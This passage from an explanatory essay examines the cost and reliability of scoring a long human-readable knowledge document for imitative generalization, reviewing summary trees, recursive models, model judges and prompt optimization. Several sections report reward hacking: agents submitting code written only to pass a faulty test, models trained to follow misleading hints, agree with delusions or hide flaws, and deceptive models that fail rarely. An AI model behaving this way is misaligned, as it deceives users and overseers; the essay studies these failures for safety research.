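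This way, developers don't have to write Z out or feed it to the predictor. The search could also be much easier, because if z is a list of a few thousand numbers, they can use gradient descent, which doesn't work on words that people have to read. Christiano hoped that searching among documents people might propose would be easier than searching among all possible neural networks.

The design also requires training Mz, which is an unsolved machine-learning problem, and running it to view any part of Z. Changing a single number in z may alter passages throughout the document, so rechecking seven nodes is no longer enough. After each step, developers would have to rejudge the whole tree, judge a sample of it, or trust a model to predict the score from z.

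Some parts of Z might never come up during the search but still affect an answer on D*. Christiano argued that training would reward the plausibility model for opening such parts, because unused material makes a document needlessly complicated. Another reader pointed out that if developers trained the amplified predictor on D and then ran it on D*, they would again be relying on a network to generalize. Christiano replied that they should train it on both sets, or train a separate predictor for each. This answers the objection but requires a further set of human judgments. Christiano later became less optimistic about Mz for other reasons.

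### What a summary leaves out

Whether developers store the tree or produce it on request, the person at the top sees only summaries. In the billion-word tree, two passages chosen at random have a 90 percent chance of appearing together only at the top node. By then each passage has been summarized six times, and each 100-word summary covers 100 million words. If summarizers kept claims at random, one in a million would reach the top.

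People summarizing passages can't always tell which details matter. Someone summarizing a passage about docks has no reason to mention that a harbour closed in January unless they know what another passage says about copper exports. Arranging Z by subject would bring many related passages closer together. The person combining summaries could also send questions back down the tree, such as whether any passage below is relevant to exports in January. But sending a question to every passage requires another million judgments, and sending it only to promising branches means relying on the summaries to identify them.

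In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) built trees like this for whole books, mostly novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 short passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. At every level of the tree, people wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries.

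Their records are a rare source of real labelling times:

| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Read a passage | 2.5 minutes |
| Read a passage and write a summary | 6.5 minutes |
| Compare two summaries, when doing three comparisons per passage | 1.8 minutes |
| Read a whole book | over 12 hours |
| Write a summary after reading the book | over 1 hour |

Tasks higher in the tree generally took 10 to 15 minutes, whether labellers wrote one summary or made three comparisons, so ten minutes per node is a reasonable guess for Z. Wu and colleagues estimated that reading and summarizing a whole book takes more than 50 times as long as one task from the tree. In the time it took to produce their 100,000 labels, labellers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

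Splitting the books saved time only because people labelled a small sample of nodes and the model did the rest. Writing all 220 or so summaries in one tree would have taken people roughly 27 hours, about twice as long as reading the book and summarizing it. Even a model trained only on the first group of passages in each book, and on the node that combined them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on nodes from the entire tree.

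Distilling the whole tree into one model would have saved little computation when summarizing new books, because most of the computation goes into the passages at the bottom of the tree. The same is true for Z as long as a model has to read the text. A distilled judge saves much more computation if it works from a compact code.

To test the summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen. These readers gave just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries six points out of seven, as they did some summaries by people. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they scored lower than its work on any single node because mistakes at each level carried over to the next. When labellers judged the higher nodes for training, they compared a summary only with the summaries below it and not with the book, so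 they treated mistakes in those lower summaries as fact. They also agreed less often when the lower summaries were incoherent.

How quickly such mistakes build up depends on how the pieces are combined. If each passage has a 99 percent chance of being right and a conclusion needs all ten passages below it to be right, the conclusion has a 90 percent chance of being right. That chance falls to 37 percent one level up and to less than one in 20,000 at the next. A plausibility score is less sensitive to mistakes because a small error in one passage changes the total only slightly, but a missed contradiction is a large error.

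Other mistakes came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also worried about clues in mysteries that turn out to matter much later, and about resentment that builds up through details too minor for any chapter summary. Z could contain both kinds of pattern. GPT-3 could process only about 1,500 words at a time and was far weaker than today's models, which would probably avoid many of these mistakes, though a larger reading window helps only when related passages fall inside it.

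In a small test by Wu and colleagues, summaries were more useful when the question was known in advance. Using 100 questions about books and film scripts, they judged that the ordinary final summary gave a correct answer to 10. The number rose to 29 when they included the question in the instructions at every node, but this required running the entire tree again for every question. For Z, people would first have to suspect a conflict, and each suspected conflict would then require a fresh pass through a million passages.

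### Models that call themselves

Recent systems let a model decide how to split a text. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) kept the text outside the model as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut them up, send the pieces to other copies of a model and store their answers in more variables. This lets it work through texts of more than ten million tokens (words or parts of words), far more than GPT-5 can read at once.

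Two of their tests resemble the judgments that Z requires. The answer depends on nearly every entry in a list in OOLONG, and on nearly every pair of entries in OOLONG-Pairs. The table gives scores out of 100 for the model alone, for an agent that summarizes the text as it goes, and for one to three levels of recursion.

| Model and test | Alone | Summarizing | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
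|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 0.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

The results for pairs suggest that recursion can help find interactions in a long text. It raised GPT-5's score from almost nothing to 76, while summarizing didn't help. But the test had only 20 questions, on inputs of roughly 24,000 words, and each question said what to look for in a pair. Someone checking Z for contradictions doesn't know beforehand what the conflicting statements will be about.

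Extra levels made Qwen3-Coder worse. It often made syntax errors in its code, and with more levels those errors affected more of the work. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) reports similar problems with DeepSeek v3.2. One level of recursion raised that model's score on OOLONG from 0 to 42.1 percent, but a second level led it to make endless calls. On a simple search for one phrase, recursion cut its accuracy from 100 to 70 percent and increased the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. The experiment used 20 samples per condition and a single run. Stronger models may handle more levels, as GPT-5 did, but the billion-word tree needs six levels above the passages.

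The computation needed to read Z once looks affordable. One level of recursion on OOLONG cost an average of 43 cents for about 100,000 words. If the cost grew in proportion to length, a billion words would cost about $4,400 at 2025 prices. Comparing pairs would cost far more. OOLONG-Pairs cost 33 cents a question, and if that cost grew in proportion to the number of pairs, the same Z would cost about $570 million. A search would incur either cost again for each of many versions of Z, except where it could reuse earlier work.

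*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Splitting a text makes each piece less confusing, so weak models working on pieces often beat a strong model that reads everything at once. But splitting introduces errors when one piece depends on another, and combining the answers badly introduces more. Splitting therefore works well when the pieces have little to do with each other. That may be true when predicting a dog's breed from Z, but it isn't when scoring the whole of Z.

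Later designs separate the pieces more strictly. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model pauses its work, opens a fresh context for a smaller problem, and gets back only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same method. This keeps each context short and free of the false starts behind an answer, but a model combining ten answers has no access to the work that produced them unless it makes another call.

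### Why a long proof is easier to check

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that checked the proof of the classification of finite simple groups by translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. The agents took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code.

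The result has 2.05 million declarations, such as definitions and theorems, almost twice the number of nodes in the billion-word tree. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid, checked every logical step. The work also revealed a flaw in a published argument for one of the main theorems, and the contributors proved the theorem a different way.

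Lean's checks are exact, so a proof made of correct steps is correct, however many there are. Judges who were right about 99.9 percent of the nodes in the billion-word tree would still misjudge 1,100 of them, and nobody would know which. A mathematician or agent can also use a theorem without knowing its proof, because the theorem's statement contains everything later steps need, whereas a 100-word summary of a passage about docks might leave out something needed later.

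It also matters much less who works on a Lean proof, because the kernel would reject an invalid step even if the agents guessed, copied one another or made mistakes. People still have to check that the definitions and the final theorem mean what they should, but that is a small part of the work. With plausibility scores, human judgment is the standard, so there is no independent program to catch a bad score.

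Software could check parts of Z exactly. If someone translated the three claims about the mine into formal logic, the software would find the contradiction immediately. But a person or model would have to judge whether the translation was faithful, and a logical check can't measure how believable it is that a breed's name depends on the ground beneath the dog.

### Many copies with the same fault

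Random errors in a large tree partly cancel out. If every node in the billion-word tree had an independent error of about 0.01 nats, the total would typically be off by about 10 nats, but if all the errors went in the same direction, it would be off by 11,000. Errors in the same direction are a real danger when copies of one model, with the same training and instructions, judge most of the nodes.

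Asking more copies of a model to check each judgment has the same weakness. If each copy misses 10 percent of contradictions and their errors are independent, all five of five copies would miss only 1 contradiction in 100,000. But if the copies miss the same contradictions for the same reason, five are no better than one.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small change in instructions affected many agents at once. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. They could report the test or submit correct code that failed it, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent broke this rule. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 percent broke it in the first round, before they could see their teammates' work. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions,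 which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated.

From the second round on, agents in teams could also open a file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted, so one agent's cheat could serve as an example to the rest. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues had argued that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than a team of people, because developers train them only to solve the problem and don't have to manage politics or conflicting preferences. The experiment shows that agents with a common task can fail together, though it concerned programming, and judging passages may offer fewer opportunities to cheat.

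Developers could stop bad examples from spreading by keeping the copies apart and passing on only their answers. They could also use different models for different nodes and have people recheck a sample. None of this would correct an error that all the models share and the human checkers miss. Such an error would also affect which Z the search finds, because an edit that the judges overrate raises the total as much as one that deserves the same score.

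## Replacing people with models trained on their judgments

The billion-word tree has 1.1 million nodes, and even a document of a few pages needs a separate prediction for every example in D. Getting that many judgments is practical only if people make a small sample of them and two models make the rest. One model is trained to imitate people's plausibility scores, and the other is trained to imitate their conditional predictions.

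### Turning comparisons into scores

The plausibility model learns from people's choices between pairs of documents. It gives each document a score s, and training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices, usually on the assumption that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

If 88 percent of people prefer A, its score should be 2 nats higher.

However, comparisons can get the size of a difference wrong. The search adds plausibility scores to log probabilities, so both must use the same scale. Suppose tired labellers choose at random one time in five. Even an absurd document then wins 10 percent of its comparisons, and the formula turns a 90 percent preference into a gap of 2.2 nats. The white-pixel rule was 15 nats less plausible than the sensible description of a husky, but a model trained on these labellers' choices would learn a gap of about 2. The rule could then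 win with only a small advantage in fit to D.

For conditional predictions, people compare two answers to the same question. Their choices give the odds between the answers, and these odds determine each answer's probability because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. If "husky" is nine times as likely as "malamute" and no other breed is possible, "husky" has a probability of 90 percent. Odds between documents can't be converted to probabilities this way, because nobody can list every possible Z.

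Both imitations have to interpret the same document, and Barnes suggested in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* that they share parameters. She also noted that the method is easiest to analyse if models can imitate most human behaviour. With weaker models, the answers on D* would depend on both people's beliefs and the models' limitations.

### How many labels the search needs

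Because the imitations only have to be accurate near the document the search has reached, developers collect fresh labels and retrain as it moves on. Take the earlier example of 1,000 candidate documents of 1,500 words and 100,000 examples in D. Suppose developers retrain 20 times. Each time, people make 1,000 comparisons of documents and 5,000 predictions, using each document they read for 50 predictions. At the end, they make 10,000 predictions on D* from the final document. At 238 words a minute for reading and one minute for a prediction, the illustration comes to this:

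| Human judgments | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of two documents | 20,000 | 4,200 |
| Predictions on D | 100,000 | 1,900 |
| Predictions on D* | 10,000 | 170 |

The total is about 6,300 hours, or three working years, instead of 830. The comparisons take two-thirds of those hours because people have to read two whole documents each time. Showing them only the passages that differ would save most of the comparison time, but they would miss any conflict between those passages and the rest of the document.

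If Z is too long to read, each label has to come from amplification or debate. A 2,000-word debate takes a little over eight minutes, so labeling the 110,000 predictions alone would take about 15,000 hours. That is still far less than judging everything by hand. The number of labels is realistic, since Wu and colleagues used about 100,000 to train their book summarizer.

The budget depends heavily on how quickly the imitations go out of date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this question, including whether a judge trained on today's answers is "future-proof". *BenGER* (2026), which compares GPT-5.4-mini's marks for German legal exam answers with those of human reviewers, suggests why it matters. Across all answers, the model's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average. However, the model passed a statistical test of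 whether it could replace an expert only on answers written by people, and failed it on answers written by models. A search for Z produces machine-written documents, so labels for human-written documents may be a poor guide to how people would judge what the search produces.

### The same-distribution argument

Christiano trusts the final model because its training questions are a random sample of the questions it will answer. In the comments on Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), a reader asked whether this only moved the problem to the model that imitates people, since that model has the same odd built-in preferences as the direct predictor. Christiano answered that those preferences do harm mainly when a network is given a new kind of question. Here, people can label as many questions from D* as they need, and neural networks do well on more questions of the same kind.

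Another reader objected that two networks with different architectures would answer some questions differently even after training on identical labels. Human beliefs therefore don't determine every answer. But people with access to Z can check a random sample of the answers and measure how often each network's answers differ from their judgment, which they couldn't do for a direct predictor on D*.

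Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, raised the problem of rare failures. Suppose people label N questions and the model then answers 10N more. A model that randomly gives a catastrophic answer to one question in 10N on average has about a 90 percent chance of giving none during training and a 63 percent chance of giving at least one afterwards. Hubinger agreed that a finite sample does not rule out a deceptive model that fails only occasionally.

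Christiano accepted that developers would also need a technique such as adversarial training to handle rare failures. In adversarial training, they look for inputs that make the model fail and train it on those. But he thought the method would still be progress, because without it people couldn't tell a good answer on D* from a bad one, so they couldn't recognize the failures that adversarial training is meant to find.

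Checking more answers is a laborious substitute. If people check 10,000 random answers and find no disasters, they can be 95 percent confident that the disaster rate is below about 300 in a million. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they would have to check three million answers and find none.

Random checks also require that the model can't tell which questions people will check. A model might behave well until a question contains something that no training question could, such as news from the following year. Christiano acknowledged that the questions will change between training and use. He regarded this as the ordinary problem of making networks robust, the only problem the method was meant to leave unsolved.

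The models that help people must not rely on generalizing from D to D* either, so Christiano wanted developers to train them on both sets or train separate models. Amplification would have to start again on D*, with people first answering easy questions unaided and the models gradually helping with harder ones. If this took 100,000 predictions instead of 10,000, the extra 90,000 would add 1,500 hours at one minute each, or 12,600 hours if every prediction required a debate.

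Another worry was that the imitation might itself learn facts about D. It could then predict the recorded answers well whatever Z contained, so the search would not favor a Z that included those facts. Christiano replied that developers train the imitation only to match people's predictions, never the recorded answers. Learning more about D therefore doesn't help the imitation unless the knowledge is in Z, where it can change people's predictions. The drawback is that developers can't train the imitation on any of the correct answers in D, which are free and can number in the billions, and have to pay for human judgments instead.

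A reader also asked whether an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. Christiano said it would, because ordinary classifiers also imitate human labels. Similarly, a search through thousands of documents will tend to favour those the imitations overrate, which is another reason to keep collecting new labels.

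### The computing bill

Using models in place of people replaces most of the human hours with computation. A simple way to estimate how much computation is to count tokens. Running a network once over a text is called a forward pass. Training also requires working backwards through the network to work out how to adjust it. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes.

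Suppose each question has 200 tokens, each candidate document has 2,000 (about 1,500 words), and the imitation is the same size as the direct predictor. For each example in D, the costs are:

- Training the direct predictor once: 3 × 200 = 600 tokens.
- Judging 1,000 candidates: 1,000 × (2,000 + 200) = 2.2 million tokens.

The second figure is about 3,700 times the first, however large D is. If the direct predictor needs five passes through the data, the ratio falls to about 730. If the search needs a million candidates, the ratio rises to 3.7 million.

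Nearly all of this computation goes into conditional predictions, which take 220 billion tokens if D has 100,000 examples. The plausibility model processes each candidate only once, for a total of 2 million tokens over the whole search. Plausibility is harder for people to judge, but running a model that imitates their judgment takes very little compute.

Developers can save a lot by putting the document before the question. The network then processes each document once, stores the intermediate results, and reuses them for every question. This is called caching. Sampling D saves more:

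| How the imitation judges 1,000 candidates | Cost, in training passes of the direct predictor |
|---|---|
| Rereads the document for every question | 3,700 |
| Stores the processed document and reuses it | 330 |
| Stores the document and uses 1 percent of D | 3 |

The table slightly understates the computation needed with caching, because each new token still has to be compared with the stored ones, and that work grows with the length of Z. This makes little difference at 2,000 tokens. For a trillion-word Z, nobody could store the results or compare every question with all of them, so the imitation would have to work from selected passages or a compact code. The table also leaves out the computation for training the imitations and for any debates that produced their labels.

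### How exact the imitations must be

The search adds up one log probability for every example, so small errors add up as well. Suppose D has a million examples and, for one document, the imitation overestimates people's log probabilities by an average of 0.001 nats per example. An error of that size would raise the probability of a correct answer from 90 percent to 90.09 percent. Together, the errors would add 1,000 nats to the document's total. A rival document that was 100 nats more plausible and fitted D equally well would lose by 900 nats.

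An error that affects both documents equally cancels out. The dangerous errors are those that depend on how a document is written. For example, the imitation might slightly overestimate how well people can apply a long list of numbered rules.

Sampling has a similar limit, even if the imitation is perfect. Suppose the difference in fit between two documents varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The average over 10,000 sampled examples then has an error of about 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001 nats. Over a million examples, that again adds up to about 1,000 nats. Reducing the error to 50 nats, so that a gap of 100 would stand out, would require sampling 800,000 of the million examples. As with human labellers, a small sample is therefore enough only early in the search.

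People can correct for bias by labelling some of the examples themselves. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method, called prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = model's average over all examples − average of (model − person) over the labelled examples.

This removes the bias on average, whatever its size, but leaves an error that depends on the number of human labels. Suppose people label 10,000 of the million examples, and the gap between the imitation and the person varies by 0.1 nats from one example to the next. The corrected total then has an error of about 1,000 nats. If people's log probabilities varied by 0.5 nats, using the 10,000 labels alone would give an error of 5,000 nats, and matching the corrected estimate would take 25 times as many.

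Real model judges seldom agree with people often enough for such a large saving. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 with people on 39,716 choices between two chatbot answers. The model made the same choice 68 percent of the time. If someone used it with m human labels to estimate the win rate of one of two equally good chatbots, the expected squared error would be about 0.32/m after the simple correction, compared with 0.25/m from the human labels alone. The model disagrees with people so often that ignoring it would be better. Giving its choices less weight would make them useful, but would save only about 13 percent of the labels. By the same calculation, a model with 85 percent agreement would save about half.

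Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were even smaller. Their theorem is about scoring models on tests with correct answers, so it doesn't apply directly to Z. But Z is meant to contain everything a strong model knows, so it would probably also be at the limit of what available models can judge.

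### What model judges cost and how well they match people

Early work suggested that model judges could be inexpensive. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports paying about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments by GPT-4, or four cents each. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two biases in judges of that period. Most of them tended to choose the answer shown first, and they could rate an answer higher when it was padded with repeated list items.

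*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found that the preference for long answers had nearly disappeared. Some judges still favoured an answer because of its position. GPT-5.4 favoured one position by 8.3 percentage points, choosing it about 58 percent of the time. If it compared two equally plausible versions of Z, this bias would look like a difference of 0.33 nats between them. Developers can remove the bias by showing each pair in both orders, which doubles the computation. Repeating the comparison in the same order wouldn't reveal it, because a biased judge can still be consistent. Two of the judges with the strongest position bias were also among the most consistent, giving the same verdict almost every time.

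The best model judges agreed with experts on about 85 percent of the comparisons in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers on which people had stated a preference. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, so Norman and colleagues corrected for it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa for 85 percent agreement was about 0.48. Scores were more spread out on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. The best judge was right 96 percent of the time, but 14 of the 21 judges had a lower rate of agreement there than on MT-Bench. MT-Bench is probably the better guide to how well a model could imitate people's judgments of plausibility, because plausibility is a question of what people believe.

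*PaperBench* comes closest to the tree of judgments described earlier. In this test, AI agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, and a judge checks each attempt against a tree of requirements, about 416 per paper on average. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, compared model judges with expert graders on attempts at five papers:

| Judge | Cost per attempt | F1 score |
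|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |
| Human expert, 12 hours at $100 an hour | $1,200 | Used as the standard |

The F1 score combines the share of a judge's verdicts that are correct with the share of the cases it should have caught that it did catch. Random guessing scored 0.49. With 416 requirements per attempt, judging each requirement cost about 16 cents with o3-mini and nearly $3 with an expert. o1 cost more than 12 times as much as o3-mini and scored only 0.01 higher.

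The judge read about 50 million tokens per attempt, or 120,000 per requirement, because it received the paper and the relevant files again for each one. The same repeated reading makes a search for Z expensive. Starace and colleagues reported that an experimental version of their judge cut the cost of grading to about a tenth.

Longer and less structured work is harder to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as reports and slide decks, and each comparison took more than an hour. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 65.7 percent of the time, and they agreed with one another 70.8 percent of the time. The grader was only about five points worse than a second professional, but the professionals' own rate of agreement is a low standard. The grader agreed with people less well when judging work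 by capable OpenAI models. If related models wrote the candidates for Z and scored their plausibility, their errors might favour the same documents.

Results are somewhat better for legal work. According to *LexRubric* (2026), an expert charged about $1.50 to mark one answer to a legal question. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, agreed with experts on 79 percent of the individual items, with a kappa of 0.59. In the German study, the model's marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average. The highest and lowest human marks for the same answer typically differed by almost 24 points, so the model was well within the range of human disagreement.

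When people disagree, though, a model that imitates them may learn only one side's judgments. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, 2026) had three Thai bar examiners and 26 models mark the same 15 answers. On ten of them, everyone gave similar marks. The other five reached the correct conclusion but omitted an important citation, and the grading rules didn't cover this. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points and the third gave 1 or 2. Twenty-two of the 26 models agreed with the majority, and none consistently gave marks as low as the third examiner's. A plausibility model could similarly make a claim look uncontroversial when a third of informed people would reject it.

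### Cheaper judges with the same errors

Some models can imitate a judgment more cheaply than a general-purpose language model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two "decision models", which write no text and return a probability for each permitted answer, as a conditional prediction requires. On 5,003 judgments that people had also made, the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models, depending on the models compared and the setup. In the main test, the language models were significantly more accurate in only 9 of 54 comparisons.

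One of the two, Perplexity's Decider, cost $0.02 per million tokens. The 220 billion tokens for 1,000 candidates and 100,000 examples would cost about $4,400 at that price, or $550,000 at GPT-5.4's price of $2.50 per million. The same work would take 830 years of human labor. Computation is clearly affordable at this scale, but the larger search Christiano had in mind, with perhaps a million candidates and a billion examples, would cost about $44 billion even at the Decider's price. Caching could reduce this to about $4 billion.

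Decision models also made many of the same mistakes as the language models. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models matched the most confident wrong answers of Jev, the other decision model, 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the errors had been independent. Sending Jev's least confident cases to a language model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Most of the judges also gave lower ratings than people on average. Summing over a million examples would magnify a shared bias of this kind.

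Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they match people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a panel of five judges by rewriting the parts of the instructions on which they disagreed most. On one set of text summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On two other sets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the targets chosen in advance. Developers could use disagreement between models to choose which cases to send to people, but people would also need to check cases on which all the models agree.

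### Falling prices

The price of a model's judgment is falling fast, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of benchmark performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate of about 25-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another.

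If prices fell 10-fold every year, a search that costs $44 billion today would cost about $44 million in three years. But the direct predictor would also get cheaper. If both costs fell at the same rate, 1,000 candidates would still cost 3,700 times as much as one training pass. Developers may also spend their savings on a larger predictor and more data, and the search would then have to grow to match. Better models might imitate people more accurately and need fewer labels for corrections. If they don't, the labelling in the small example would still take three working years and would make up a growing share of the cost.

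## Choosing a document that is cheaper to evaluate

Amplification, debate and learned imitations are all meant to reduce the work of judging a long text. Developers could also choose a different kind of Z, such as a neural network. A network can hold knowledge that would fill an enormous text, and it is much easier to search over, but people then have to judge what its parts do instead of reading claims.

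### Searching over text

A search over text has no gradient to follow, so it has to proceed by changing the wording, checking whether people's predictions improve, and trying again. To keep the search from producing nonsense, Barnes suggested in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* having labellers write different descriptions of each breed and training a model to propose similar ones.

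Language models can now make such proposals without special training. In prompt optimization, one model follows written instructions while another rewrites them to improve the results. The first model's weights stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the text. This resembles a search for Z, except that a model replaces the labeller and there is no plausibility score.

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared a method of this kind with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Their optimizer shows a language model a few attempts at a task, with scores and comments, and asks it for better instructions. If the new version does better on the same examples, the optimizer tests it on a larger set and may develop it further. These are their scores for Qwen3 8B, a small open model:

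| Task | Before | Reinforcement learning (24,000 attempts) | Optimized text | Attempts for the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME-2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
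| Other mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

On average, the text search used about a sixth as many attempts and got a better result. But it had the advantage of comments that could describe what had gone wrong, whereas reinforcement learning received only a number. For these tasks, a capable model also mainly needs instructions on how to proceed, which can fit on a page or two. A D with billions of examples may contain far more information than would fit in that space.

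The text search needed to learn from only 79 to 737 attempts. It used most of the others to score candidate instructions and decide which to keep. Scoring documents on D adds the same kind of work to a search for Z.

*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the benefits of prompt optimization vary widely between tasks. The paper separates variation in reward due to differences between prompts from variation due to randomness in the model's responses. If randomness causes most of the variation, a search has to score each prompt many times to tell which is better.

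### What readers can see in the text

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used the same optimizer to test how much a reader can learn from the finished text. They designed three tasks in which a model could earn reward by misbehaving. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint toward a wrong answer, and the model was rewarded for following it. The second rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI uncritically. The third asked for a chain of words linked by common phrases and a critique of it, and an automatic grader tended to give lower scores when the model admitted flaws.

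Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls as the text search, which had a budget of 1,000 scored attempts. But in two of the three tasks, no text fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved. A developer who chose a Z made of text over a direct predictor would face the same trade, losing some performance in exchange for a search that takes much less compute.

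The optimized instructions were also easier to judge. When models misbehaved often, a monitoring model found the strategy more reliably in the instructions than in the reasoning that the reinforcement-trained models wrote before answering. Biddulph and Carroll had GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 judge 500 sets of instructions and 500 records of reasoning for signs of the strategy. The two judges disagreed on 4.2 percent of the instructions and 18 percent of the reasoning, so judgments of the instructions should need less repetition.

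Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete bad instructions, which has roughly the effect that a low plausibility score would have in a search for Z. In the word-chain task, the misbehaviour rate fell from 47 to 25 percent when the editor was told which trick to look for, but only to 43 percent when it was given just a general definition of cheating. With the general definition, the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", because it had not been told that every user asked for criticism. The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two tasks, so the missing context was probably the main problem. People scoring Z could make the same mistake if they saw a passage without knowing how others would use it.

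Long instructions often contain material that has no effect. Biddulph and Carroll divided each text into segments and had a model propose which ones to remove. They could cut texts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95 percent of the reward, and the monitor still found the misbehaviour as often as before. Their settings imply about 10,000 model calls per shortened text, ten times the number allowed for the original search. That is too many to make for every document people compare during a search for Z, but it could be worthwhile for the final one.

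Readable sentences can still have effects that are hard to see. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, some texts included instructions never to use a weak connection and always to make the chain three words long. Neither rule is suspicious alone, but when the model couldn't satisfy both, it tended to use a weak connection without mentioning that it was weak. A person checking one statement at a time would miss this, as with the claims about the mine.

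Agrawal and colleagues searched for harmful text and found that adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions for a mathematics test cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76 to 10 percent. The model started copying a placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of filling in its answer. Such trivia might mislead a learned imitation of people, even though it would hardly mislead people themselves. A search that relied on the imitation could then favour or reject a document for reasons that no reader would notice.

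### A network with labels on its parts

Some knowledge is hard to convey in text, however good the search is. Barnes's example is a blind person who has to label photos of dogs. The text would have to explain how to calculate edges and other simple features from the brightness of each pixel, then how to combine them into ears and tails. A 224-by-224-pixel photo has about 50,000 pixels, and a basic edge filter needs nine multiplications per pixel, or about 450,000 in total. At ten seconds each, these would take the labeller about 1,250 hours, and recognising a husky would require many such filters.

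Barnes proposes instead that Z be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. One note might read "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears", and another might identify the output for huskies. The blind labeller can run the network on a photo and see whether it detects pointed ears, a fluffy coat and a tail. The text is much shorter because it doesn't have to explain how the network detects these features. The labeller can also use the detectors to answer other questions about the photo.

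If W stands for the network's weights and A for the annotations, the search now looks for the pair that maximizes

log Prior(W, A) + Σ log P(y | x, W, A).

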